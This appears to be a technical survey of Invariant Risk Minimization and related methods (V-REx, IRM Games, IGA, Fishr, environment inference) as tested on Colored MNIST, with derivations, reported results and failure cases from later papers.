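ERM uses only the last column, so it selects the combination of shape and color. The squared gradient of that predictor is 0.0033, so a penalty weight of 1 would change almost nothing. With the weight of about 91,000 used in the experiment, the same predictor has a penalty of about 300, while the shape rule has none. Guessing also has no penalty, but its loss is higher than the shape rule's. IRMv1 can therefore remove color and keep shape even though no one has identified color as the problem.

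Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) develop the connection between invariance and calibration in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on an unstable correlation. They prove that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across those environments. Conversely, adjusting the output values of any invariant classifier can make it calibrated without raising its squared error in any environment.

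Wald and colleagues also note that a model calibrated in several environments is calibrated in any linear combination of them. The test environment of Colored MNIST is such a combination, with the weights 8 and −7 derived earlier. A model that is calibrated at every output value in both training environments must therefore be calibrated in the test environment, even though the correlation with color is reversed there.

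Calibration at every output value is a stricter condition than a zero gradient in IRMv1, because the gradient is an average over all images and overconfidence at some logits can cancel underconfidence at others. Still, the penalty seems to improve calibration in practice. In experiments on red and green digits, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that calibration improved as the influence of the IRMv1 penalty grew, while ERM was overconfident in the test environment.

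### The first results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the two training environments and reported the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. They also listed two hypothetical models for comparison.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Grayscale oracle | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
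| Best invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |

ERM's accuracy is close to the color rule's 85% in training and 10% at test, but higher in both cases, for separate reasons. Switching entirely from color to shape would raise test accuracy by 65 points, so ERM's extra 7.1 points correspond to following shape on about 11% of the test images where the two disagree. This is plausible for a real network because the best pooled predictor favors color by only 0.64 in log-odds, and a real network's logits vary from image to image, so shape will sometimes outweigh color.

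This habit would slightly lower ERM's accuracy on new images from the training environments, to about 84%, so memorized labels must account for roughly 3.5 points of the reported 87.4%. The network has about 306,000 parameters, or six per training image, which gives it ample capacity to memorize labels.

Did ERM fail to learn shape? A later rerun suggests that it learned shape rather well. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, repeated the experiment with the original network and hyperparameters, and also tested the trained networks on digits without color. ERM scored 86.4% in training and 14.0% on the colored test set, but 71.0% on the grayscale digits. Ramé and colleagues describe the ERM network as using shape only slightly. The grayscale score suggests instead that the network reads the digits nearly as well as the oracle but lets color overrule them, like the best pooled predictor.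 (The drop from 17.1% to 14.0% is several times the spread between runs, so some detail of the ERM training probably differed.)

In the rerun, IRM scored 71.0% in training and 65.6% at test, close to the original result. It scored 66.1% on grayscale digits, almost the same as on digits with misleading colors. Its remaining gap to the oracle therefore seems to come mostly from poorer digit recognition, and only a little from leftover dependence on color. ERM scored higher than IRM on the grayscale digits, but this comparison is limited evidence because neither network had seen uncolored images in training.

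Arjovsky and colleagues write that the oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly". The difference in test accuracy is 6.1 points, which is small next to the 50 points between IRM and ERM but more than twice the standard deviation of IRM's runs.

The authors are more cautious about whether the network is invariant. For each model they plotted how often the label is 1 at each value of the logit, with a separate curve for each environment. If a model is invariant, its curves coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, but they still separated at extreme logits, where the network is most confident. The authors suspect this is because few images have such logits, so any method would struggle to estimate small differences between the environments there, let alone remove them. They add that a linear classifier cannot always express the relation between logit and label, and suggest that penalties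 which check for more than rescaling might help.

### Warm-up and a penalty weight of 91,257

The result depends on an unusual training schedule. For the first 190 steps the penalty weight is 1, which makes training nearly identical to ERM. The weight then jumps to 91,257.186 and stays there until training ends after 501 steps. From then on, the code divides the whole objective by the penalty weight to keep the gradients manageable. Each step uses all 25,000 images of each environment.

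The network has two hidden layers of 390 units. The optimizer is Adam, which adapts its step sizes to past gradients, with a learning rate of about 0.00049. According to Ramé and colleagues, these values came from a random search over 50 trials. Researchers later disagreed about which data such a search may use to choose the best values. Kamath and colleagues, who reused the network, describe a similar search over wide ranges, with the warm-up length drawn from 50 to 250 steps and the final penalty weight from 100 to a million.

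The formula for the gradient helps to explain why a warm-up is needed. Consider the shape rule again, with logit $\pm b$. Its penalty is

$$\lambda\, b^2\big[s(b)-0.75\big]^2 ,$$

which is zero at $b=0$ and at the correct value $b=\ln 3$, but positive in between. Near $b=0.5$ it peaks at about 370 when $\lambda$ is 91,257. Moving from guessing to the correct rule improves the prediction loss by only 0.13. A network that starts with very small logits and the full penalty would have to climb this hill for almost no reward, so it is likely to stay near guessing. During the warm-up there is effectively no hill, and the network can build up large logits before the penalty arrives. A network has many more ways to change than a rule with one parameter, so this is only a sketch of the difficulty.

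Experiments in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) fit this sketch. Lopez-Paz and Bottou also co-wrote the original IRM paper. The experiments tested nine methods with penalties or similar devices on Colored MNIST, after 0 to 250 epochs of ordinary ERM training. Without ERM training first, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights, even though the experimenters used test scores to choose the best stopping point. In a comparison of starting points, IRMv1 reached 54.0% from random parameters and 68.9% from a network trained with ERM. Too much ERM training beforehand was also harmful and could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

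Zhang and colleagues then started the methods from the correct solution. They trained a network on digits without the color clue and continued training it on the colored data, using the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy fell for the six methods they report, including IRMv1, as the networks came to rely on color. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have spurious solutions of its own, or that it may be too weak to keep the network at the correct solution. Better initialization alone can't fix either problem.

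Full batches also reduce error in the penalty. The penalty squares an average over a finite number of images, so sampling error raises its expected value. Even the perfect shape rule, whose true penalty is zero, has an expected penalty of about 0.8 on 25,000 images at a weight of 91,257, which is more than its prediction loss of 0.56. With 256 images, the expected penalty would be about 80. For small batches, Arjovsky and colleagues recommend multiplying the gradients of two independent batches instead of squaring one, which removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* lists a batch size of 256 and the same penalty weight for its own run of IRM, so its test of the method was probably much noisier than the original. It also found that dividing the loss did not help in every setting, and reported whichever version did better.

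Others also had trouble with the schedule. One developer, in the code repository *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, increased the penalty gradually and asked readers for hyperparameters that would make training stable. After finding the official code, the developer concluded that the important thing was to begin with what is effectively ERM. In *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?*, the original version worked only when the penalty jumped at about 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, made IRM work fairly consistently, even without a jump.

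Later recipes are somewhat simpler. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that clearing Adam's stored history after the warm-up improves IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains with plain ERM for 400 steps, then with the penalty for 200 more, trying penalty weights between 50 and 5,000. It suggests that ERM pretraining can probably replace more delicate penalty schedules, and that lowering the learning rate afterwards makes training steadier. The original warm-up was already close to ERM pretraining, so the main simplification may be no longer having to find the exact step and weight of the jump.

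### Matching features given the label

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that conditional domain adaptation could in principle do as well as IRM on this task. Domain adaptation methods look for features whose distribution is the same in different environments. The simplest kind ignores the labels and would not reject color, because about half the digits are red in every environment. The conditional kind compares the features separately for each label. Among images labeled 1, 80% are red in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so it would reject color. It would keep shape, which indicates label 1 on 75% of those images in both environments.

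The two principles agree here because the digits and the labels are equally frequent in every environment. If the digits 5–9 made up only 30% of one environment, with the same 25% label noise, an image showing one of them would still have label 1 with probability 75%, so shape would remain invariant in IRM's sense. But among images labeled 1, the share showing a digit from 5 to 9 would fall from 75% to about 56%. Conditional domain adaptation would then rule out shape as well. The original task never varies the mix of digits, so one can't tell from a good score which of the two principles a method needs.

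## Other learners tested on the task, 2020–2021

IRMv1 penalizes a predictor if rescaling its outputs would lower the loss in a training environment. Several papers soon tried other signs that a predictor depends on color, such as unequal losses or gradients in the two environments. We call these the 80% environment ($p_e=0.2$) and the 90% environment ($p_e=0.1$), after how often color matches the label.

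### Equal risks

A model that follows color has a lower risk in the 90% environment than in the 80% one. Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalizes that difference. Its simpler form, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R^e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\big).$$

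With $\lambda=0$ this is ERM. With a large $\lambda$, training may raise the loss in the easier environment just to bring the two environments' losses closer together.

Reducing each image to a shape bit and a color bit shows why this removes color. Let the logit be $\pm b \pm a$, where $b$ is the weight on shape and $a$ the weight on color. The difference in risk between the two environments is then

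$$R(0.2)-R(0.1)=0.05\,\big[\,a+\ln(1+e^{a-b})-\ln(1+e^{-a-b})\,\big].$$

The bracket has the same sign as $a$, so the risks are equal only if the color weight is zero. Minimizing the ordinary loss then gives $b$ = 1.10, the correct value for shape. By contrast, ERM's best predictor has a risk of 0.423 in the 80% environment and 0.286 in the 90% environment.

The other form, MM-REx, minimizes the worst weighted combination of the training risks. The weights must sum to 1 but can be negative, down to a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, the method minimizes the risk in the worse of the two training environments, which doesn't help much here because color is a good clue in both. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% test accuracy with that limit. If the limit is −7, the allowed combinations include $8R(0.2)-7R(0.1)$, which equals the risk in the test environment. MM-REx can therefore guard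 against the reversed colors without any test images, although someone has to choose how far to extrapolate.

Krueger and colleagues kept the 2019 hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues had reported for IRM. When Ramé and colleagues reran the comparison, V-REx scored 67.2% and IRM 65.6%. V-REx slightly outperformed IRM both times, using hyperparameters that had been tuned for IRM.

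V-REx also depends on when the penalty is raised. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, an early penalty pushed the network toward a constant output before it had learned anything useful. A late penalty had little effect, because a network that has memorized its training labels has almost no loss in either environment. For the same reason, ERM alone eventually lowered both the V-REx and the IRMv1 penalties. The best time to raise the penalty was when the network began to overfit, which can be detected using held-out images with the training mix of colors. Krueger and colleagues caution that they derived this rule from Colored MNIST runs and had not tested it on another task.

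Equalizing risks across environments is the wrong goal if some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier example where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear predictor with the same squared error in both is $X_2$ alone, so V-REx with a large penalty would rely on the spurious variable even more than ERM does. Krueger and colleagues derive the same kind of failure and confirm it in simulations, where IRM does much better. The problem doesn't arise in Colored MNIST because both of its training environments have 25% label noise.

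Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification. They changed its penalty slightly and derived a way to set the penalty weight. Their experiments suggest that the new version can find an invariant predictor, but only under certain conditions.

### A game between classifiers

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives each environment its own classifier and predicts with their average. Training changes each classifier only to lower the average's loss in that classifier's environment, which makes training a game with the environments as players. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its loss by changing only its own classifier.

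The paper proves that these equilibria are the same as IRM's invariant predictors. With two environments, suppose the average is at equilibrium but some other classifier $w'$ would do better in the 80% environment. Replacing that environment's classifier with $2w'-w^{90}$, where $w^{90}$ is the classifier of the 90% environment, would make the average $w'$ and lower the 80% environment's loss, which contradicts the equilibrium. So the average must be the best classifier in each environment. The proof requires a class of classifiers that contains all sums and multiples of its members.

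Training goes as follows:

1. Choose a representation. In the fixed version, F-IRM, it is the image itself. In the variable version, V-IRM, it is a network that also learns.
2. Take a batch from the 80% environment, make predictions with the average classifier, and use the errors to update only the 80% environment's classifier.
3. Do the same for the 90% environment, then recompute the average.
4. In V-IRM, update the representation to lower the total loss over both environments.
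5. Repeat from step 2. After a minimum number of steps, stop as soon as training accuracy falls below a threshold.

The stopping rule is needed because training accuracy does not settle. The paper illustrates this with F-IRM on Colored Fashion MNIST, which replaces the digits with clothing and footwear. Training accuracy swings between about 88% and 75%. When it is high, the average classifier relies heavily on color, so most of its errors are on images whose color disagrees with the label. These images make up 20% of the 80% environment but only 10% of the 90% environment. An update on the 80% environment therefore pushes its classifier away from color. The average classifier loses most of its correlation with color, and training accuracy drops. Following color would then correct many errors, especially in the 90% environment, so the next update pushes that environment's classifier back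 toward color. Accuracy recovers and the cycle repeats. Over time the two environments' classifiers develop color weights of opposite sign.

The swings are weak early in training because the 90% environment has far more images that color can help to classify, so its updates dominate. As the average gets these images right, their errors shrink, while the opposing weights in the other classifier keep growing.

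The conflict in F-IRM has a more basic cause on Colored MNIST. The loss in the 80% environment is lowest when the averaged classifier has a color weight of 1.39, and the loss in the 90% environment is lowest at 2.20. When the representation is the whole image, no average is best for both, so by the paper's theorem no equilibrium exists. Limiting the size of the weights creates an equilibrium, but not a useful one. In the two-bit version of the task, the 90% environment's classifier goes to the limit, and the other classifier compensates until the average is the best predictor for the 80% environment. That predictor still follows color whenever shape and color disagree, so it would score 10% at test.

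F-IRM scored 59.9% at test, probably because training stopped at a point in the cycle when the average had little correlation with color, not because it had found an equilibrium. The accuracy threshold was set by looking at the training curve. This requires no test images, but it requires knowing that the state with lower training accuracy is the better one.

V-IRM scored 49.1%, perhaps because its representation step lowers the pooled loss, as ERM does, and so favors color. The order changed on Colored Fashion MNIST, where V-IRM scored 70.2%, F-IRM 69.3% and IRM 55.3%. The paper emphasizes that its results vary less between runs than IRM's. On Colored MNIST, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for F-IRM and 9.6 for IRM. But IRM's was 2.5 in the original full-batch experiment, so much of the difference may come from the smaller batches. Gupta and colleagues later adapted the game to federated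 learning.

### Equal gradients

The gradient of the loss shows how each weight in a network should change to reduce error. If the network relies only on invariant features, one would expect the two environments to call for similar changes. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, turn this into a method called inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA). Let $g_e$ be the average gradient in environment $e$ and $\bar g$ the mean over the $m$ environments. IGA minimizes

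$$\frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta-t\,\bar g)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e\|g_e-\bar g\|^2 ,$$

where $t$ is a small step size. The first term is the loss after one more gradient step, and the second is the variance of the gradients.

The extra step matters because equal gradients alone don't give the right predictor. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ whose strength varies between environments. The gradients match only when $X_2$ has a coefficient of 0 and $X_1$ a coefficient of 2, twice the correct value. A gradient step of the right size then reduces the coefficient of $X_1$ to 1.

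Something similar happens in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. At the correct shape rule, the gradient for the color weight is −0.225 in the 80% environment and −0.300 in the 90% one, because giving color a little weight would help more in the 90% environment. The variance of the gradients is smallest when the color weight is zero and the shape weight is as large as possible. IGA's penalty therefore removes color but makes the predictor overconfident about shape.

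Koyama and Yamaguchi report worst-environment accuracies of 62.0% for IGA, 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. The worst environment can be a training environment or the test one, so these figures can be lower than test accuracy. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on full batches and could not get a good predictor with smaller ones, because sampling noise in the gradients inflates the variance between environments. They say this kept them from applying IGA to larger image datasets.

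Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares how much the gradients vary from image to image. It computes a separate gradient for every image, takes the variance of each weight's gradient within each environment, and penalizes differences between the environments:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_e R^e(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2 .$$

Here $v_e$ is the vector of gradient variances in environment $e$, and $\bar v$ is the mean of these vectors across environments. Ramé and colleagues argue that the variances approximate the curvature of the loss, so matching them gives the loss a similar shape around the final weights in both environments.

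Fishr is also closely related to V-REx. In the last layer, the gradient for the bias is the prediction minus the label, and the average of its square is the squared error. Matching that average across environments is V-REx with squared error in place of the logistic loss. Each of the other weights in the layer adds a similar comparison in which some images count more than others. If the inputs are a shape bit and a color bit coded as ±1, all images count equally and the comparisons are identical. In the Colored MNIST experiment, Fishr reduced the squared difference between the risks in the two training environments from 0.01 under ERM to about 0.000004, even though its penalty doesn't include the risks.

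With the 2019 network and hyperparameters, Fishr scored 69.5% at test when Ramé and colleagues applied the penalty to the last layer only, 71.2% when they applied it to all layers, and 73.8% when they applied it to every layer except the last. The 73.8% is above the grayscale oracle's 73.0%, but the network seems to have learned to use color slightly in the reversed direction. It scored 65.6% in training and 70.0% on grayscale digits, so it did best where color was reversed. A network that ignored color would score about the same on all three, and memorizing labels would raise the training score. Krueger and colleagues treat a test accuracy above the training accuracy as a warning sign for the same reason. Test accuracy also fell to 69.1% after a small change to the penalty, when Ramé and colleagues averaged the squared gradients without first subtracting their mean.

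Small batches were a problem for Fishr too. In a later setup with a different network and smaller batches, its accuracy on the reversed environment was 34.0%. Ramé and colleagues raised this to 58.9% by smoothing the variances over many steps. The same kind of smoothing raised V-REx from 55.2% to 59.9%. Both comparisons used data from the test environment to choose the settings.

### Why the task hardly separates these methods

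The table collects the scores from the original papers, with IRM's score from the same comparison in the last column.

| Method | What training tries to make equal | Training (%) | Test (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Risks | 71.5 | 68.7 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | Risks | 72.4 | 66.1 ± 1.5 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| F-IRM | Best classifier, fixed representation | 63.4 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
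| V-IRM | Best classifier, learned representation | 64.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
| IGA | Mean gradients | – | 62.0 ± 1.5 (worst environment) | 59.2 ± 1.1 (worst environment) |
| Fishr, last layer | Gradient variances | 71.0 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 65.6 ± 1.8 |
| Fishr, all layers | Gradient variances | 69.6 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 1.8 |

IRM's score ranges from 59.2% to 66.9%, depending on who ran it and how they measured it. This range is wider than any lead over IRM in the table, so a ranking across papers would mostly reflect differences in batch size, image size and scoring. Comparisons within one paper are more informative, but those for V-REx and Fishr use settings tuned for IRM, which, if anything, favors IRM.

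There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. If a representation keeps only the digit's shape, shape and label have the same joint distribution in both training environments, so anything computed from them is also the same, including the risk, the best classifier, and the mean and variance of the classifier's gradients. If the representation keeps color, the change in $p_e$ from 0.2 to 0.1 can make all of these differ. The next table gives the size of three penalties for simple rules in the two-bit version, before multiplying by the penalty weight.

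| Rule | IRMv1 | V-REx | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, best on the pooled data | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0028 |
| Shape and color, best on the pooled data | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 0.0021 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |

All three penalties are lowest for shape, although IRMv1 and V-REx need the ordinary loss to rule out guessing. For the color rule, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are equal. IGA's penalty is above zero even for shape because it includes the gradient for the color weight, which a representation without color would not have. With one binary spurious feature and two environments, all three objectives lead to a color weight of zero, so the methods differ mostly in how easily a network can be trained with each penalty.

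Fairly small changes to the task do separate the learners' scores. When Ramé and colleagues removed the label noise and kept the other settings, V-REx and last-layer Fishr both scored 95.3% at test, ERM 91.8%, and IRM 82.2%. Koyama and Yamaguchi added a blue channel that indicates whether the label noise is 25% or 75%, and varied how often blue appears. The best predictor needs both shape and blue, since the accuracy of a predictor using shape alone can fall to 25% in the worst environment. IGA scored 59.4% on this version and IRM 43.0%.

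### Inferring the environments

All the methods so far require a label for the environment each image came from. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, by Creager and colleagues, drops this requirement. The method first trains an ordinary ERM model, the reference model, on the pooled images. It then holds that model fixed and divides the images into two groups to maximize its IRMv1 penalty. Finally, it runs IRM with the two groups as environments.

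In effect, the second step sorts the images by whether the reference model classifies them correctly. An image with logit $h$ and label $y$ contributes $(s(h)-y)\,h$ to the gradient in the penalty. The contribution is positive if the prediction is wrong and negative if it is right. If the reference model is calibrated on the pooled data, the contributions sum to zero, and the penalty is largest when one group contains all the wrong predictions and the other all the right ones.

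This works on Colored MNIST because color is such a strong shortcut that the best ERM predictor follows it whenever shape and color disagree. The predictor is therefore wrong exactly when the color doesn't match the label, so one group contains the 85% of images whose color matches and the other contains the remaining 15%. Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images in both groups, because the label flips and color flips are independent. Color predicts it correctly for 100% of one group and 0% of the other, a much larger contrast than the original 90% and 80%. The test environment is also easier to reach from these groups, because it is an ordinary mixture of 10% matching and 90% mismatched images, which requires no negative weights.

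Creager and colleagues found that IRM did better at test with inferred environments than with the original ones. The inferred environments contrast much more clearly, which helps explain the result. A real reference model will not split the data so cleanly, because it sometimes relies on shape. If it trains for too long, it also memorizes the wrong labels and stops making the errors that the method relies on.

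The method also assumes that the feature ERM prefers is the spurious one. If the label noise were 5% instead of 25%, ERM would follow shape, and its errors would be the images with flipped labels. Shape would be right on 100% of one group and 0% of the other, while color would be right on 85% of each. IRM would therefore treat color as the invariant feature and discard shape. This mistake can't be detected from the pooled images, because they don't show which feature changes between sources.

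## Altered versions that expose failures, 2020–2021

Colored MNIST has one label noise level, one pair of training environments and one spurious feature. Papers from 2020 and 2021 changed each of these and reran IRMv1. It performed well under some of the changes but relied on the spurious feature under others, in some cases for reasons that can't be observed in the original settings.

### More environments, more classes and other noise levels

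Choe, Ham and Park (2020) generalize the construction in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They randomly split the 50,000 training images into any number of environments, each with its own label noise and color-flip probability. Each class has its own color, and an image whose color flips gets another class's color. The 2019 task is the special case with two environments and two classes.

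They first varied the gap between the two color-flip probabilities, keeping the average at 0.2. IRMv1 scored above chance once the gap reached 0.05, and its test accuracy rose with the gap until it was close to the grayscale model's 70.6%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which dependence on color is harder to detect when the training environments are more similar.

Adding environments did not help. With color-flip probabilities spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten. Choe and colleagues suggest that the smaller gaps between neighboring environments may hurt. The extra environments also contain nothing new, since an environment with probability 0.2 has the same distribution as an equal mixture of those with 0.1 and 0.3.

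Other changes had larger effects on test accuracy:

| Setting | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | Grayscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Five classes | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| Ten classes | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Two classes, weaker color ($p_e$ = 0.45 and 0.35) | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Two classes, no label noise | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

With ten classes, IRMv1 had a training accuracy of 83.4%, well above the 75% achievable from shape alone, so the network was still using color or had memorized labels. The ten-class penalty adds up one squared gradient per class, and Choe and colleagues suspect it should scale them differently.

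In the weaker-color setting, color is wrong 40% of the time and shape only 25%. An ideal ERM learner would therefore follow shape, but the actual ERM model lost ten points of accuracy by relying on color, while IRMv1 lost none. Without label noise, IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, even after 10,000 training steps instead of the usual 500, and both fell short of the grayscale model. Choe and colleagues attribute this to shape being so strong a clue that the difference in color between the environments was too small to exploit.

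Choe and colleagues also let the label noise differ between environments, so that shape was no longer perfectly invariant. A difference of 0.05 did no harm (IRMv1 scored 70.4%, against 66.2% with equal noise). At 0.1, which is also the difference in color-flip probability, accuracy was close to 50%, and beyond that it fell toward ERM's level. They propose that at 0.1 the network either ignores both shape and color or weighs them equally. Equal weights make sense if the environment with the more reliable color also has the noisier labels, because color then predicts better where shape predicts worse, and a mixture of the two predicts about equally well in both environments.

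They are optimistic overall, and call for ways to find or construct sufficiently diverse environments and for more stable approximations of IRM. But environments can differ a lot without being useful. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020), each digit has two colors that no other digit shares in training. The experimenters tested IRM on two of the digits, using two sets of environments. The first set had four environments, each with one fixed color per digit. The second had two environments, in which a digit's colors appeared in the ratios 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM with either set. This is to be expected, because the environments differ in how often each color appears but not in which digit it predicts. Every color identifies its digit with certainty, so color is an invariant feature of the training data.

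### A color-dependent predictor that IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 can also fail when the environments do reveal that color is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues show this in their two-bit model by changing the label noise $\eta$ as well as the color-flip probabilities. The shape bit $x_1$, the color bit $x_2$ and the label $y$ are each −1 or 1.

Their example lowers the label noise to 0.1 and uses training environments with color-flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, so shape now predicts the label better than color does in both. The table gives the predictor that each method finds with unlimited data and a squared loss. In every case, shape determines the sign of the output, and color affects only its size.

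| Method | Output, shape and color agree | Output, they disagree | Loss, $p_e=0.2$ | Loss, $p_e=0.25$ | Loss, $p_e=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ±0.94 | ±0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | ±0.80 | ±0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | ±0.96 | ±0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 depends on color more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. Both problems get worse as the penalty weight grows, because the solution moves steadily from ERM's predictor toward the one in the last row.

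The penalty allows this because IRMv1 tests only whether scaling all outputs up or down would reduce the loss. In the first training environment, shape and color agree on 74% of examples, where the output of 0.956 is slightly too high because the label averages 0.946. On the other 26%, the output of 0.294 is too low because the label averages 0.385. Scaling up would reduce the loss on the second group and increase it on the first, and these effects cancel exactly. They also cancel in the second environment, where the label averages are 0.929 and 0.5.

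The full IRM constraint allows any function on top of the representation, not just a rescaling. The best function maps 0.956 to 0.946 in the first environment and to 0.929 in the second. No single function is best in both, so the predictor fails the constraint. In the two-bit model, only two predictors satisfy it, one that uses shape alone and one that always outputs zero.

Bottou sent Kamath and colleagues a short derivation that shows when the problem arises. Write the predictor as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with $a=1-2\eta$ and $b=1-2p_e$. The IRMv1 gradient is zero when

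$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1+b\,w_2 .$$

This has to hold for two different values of $b$, so the terms that contain $b$ must balance by themselves, which gives $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, and then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. These are the two predictors that full IRM also accepts. The other possibility is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

The square root is real and nonzero only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, which for ordinary noise levels means $\eta$ below about 0.146. With the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues find the same failure when $\eta$ is below about 0.077. The 2019 task has $\eta=0.25$, so it avoids this failure under both losses. The heavy label noise that leads ERM to rely on color also removes the bad solutions of IRMv1.

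Adding environments doesn't solve this, because a predictor with a zero gradient at two color-flip probabilities has a zero gradient at all of them and so is never excluded. More environments can only change which of the accepted predictors has the lowest training loss. In the example with $\eta=0.1$, the predictor that uses only shape has the lowest loss when the average color-flip probability is between 0.29 and 0.71. But color is a weak clue on average in that range, so ERM would make little use of it too.

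The example is less damaging than the losses suggest. All three predictors follow the sign of the shape bit, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment, including the one with reversed color. The failure is in their confidence, which accuracy does not measure.

Kamath and colleagues also show that full IRM can pick the wrong predictor when there is more than one invariant feature. They construct a task with two such features. One gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other gives a lower loss in the training environments but up to 0.5 in others, which is no better than always outputting zero. IRM chooses the second because it picks between them by training loss alone.

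The other problem is sampling error. They took three environments with 25% label noise and shifted the probabilities by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly. A moderate penalty still gave nearly the same result as before, but at a larger penalty the predictor abruptly collapsed to zero. They suggest increasing the penalty weight with the amount of data, and relaxing the full constraint so that a classifier need only be close to optimal in each environment. How to relax the constraint in practice was an open question.

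### The same failure on images

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on colored digits, with 100 random choices of hyperparameters and training split for each method. On the original task with the squared loss, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though not as low as the ideal shape predictor's. With $\eta=0.1$ and color-flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, the two methods did about equally well. The theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM in this case, so the experiment confirms only part of it. A real network may not classify every digit correctly or reach the lowest value of the objective, and either could weaken the effect.

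To get closer to the two-bit model, they built a network with separate branches for the grayscale digit and the color that merge only near the output. They also flipped the task so that the label's relation to color was stable and its relation to the digit's shape varied. This flip only renames the bits in the two-bit model, but it changes a lot for a network, because the invariant feature is now trivial to read and the spurious one has to be learned from pixels.

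IRMv1's failure was clearest in the flipped task with the split network and the squared loss. It was generally harder to see with the logistic loss, but again clearer when color was the invariant feature. IRMv1 therefore seems to look better on the usual version partly because shapes are hard to learn, which keeps the network away from the solutions the theory describes.

### Environments that a network can tell apart

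Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a flaw that also affects the full IRM constraint. IRM compares environments only where they share values of the representation. If a network represents images from different environments with no values in common, the constraint is satisfied automatically. The simplest such representation encodes only which environment an image came from.

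This is useless on the original task. Shape and color agree almost equally often in both training environments, so the best possible guess at an image's environment from these two clues would be right only 52.5% of the time. Even knowing the environment would not help predict the label, because the classes are equally common in both. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that the flaw does not show up on the original task because its training environments are so alike.

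Their dataset, Colored MNIST Plus, has three colors and different class frequencies. It keeps the 25% label noise and gives label 1 to the digits 0–4. A parameter $\rho$ sets the strength of the colors:

| Environment | Images with label 1 | Usual color for label 1 | Usual color for label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 90% | Green (probability $\rho$) | Red (probability $\rho$) |
| Second training | 10% | Blue (probability $\rho$) | Red (probability $\rho$) |
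| Test | 50% | Red (80%) | Green or blue (40% each) |

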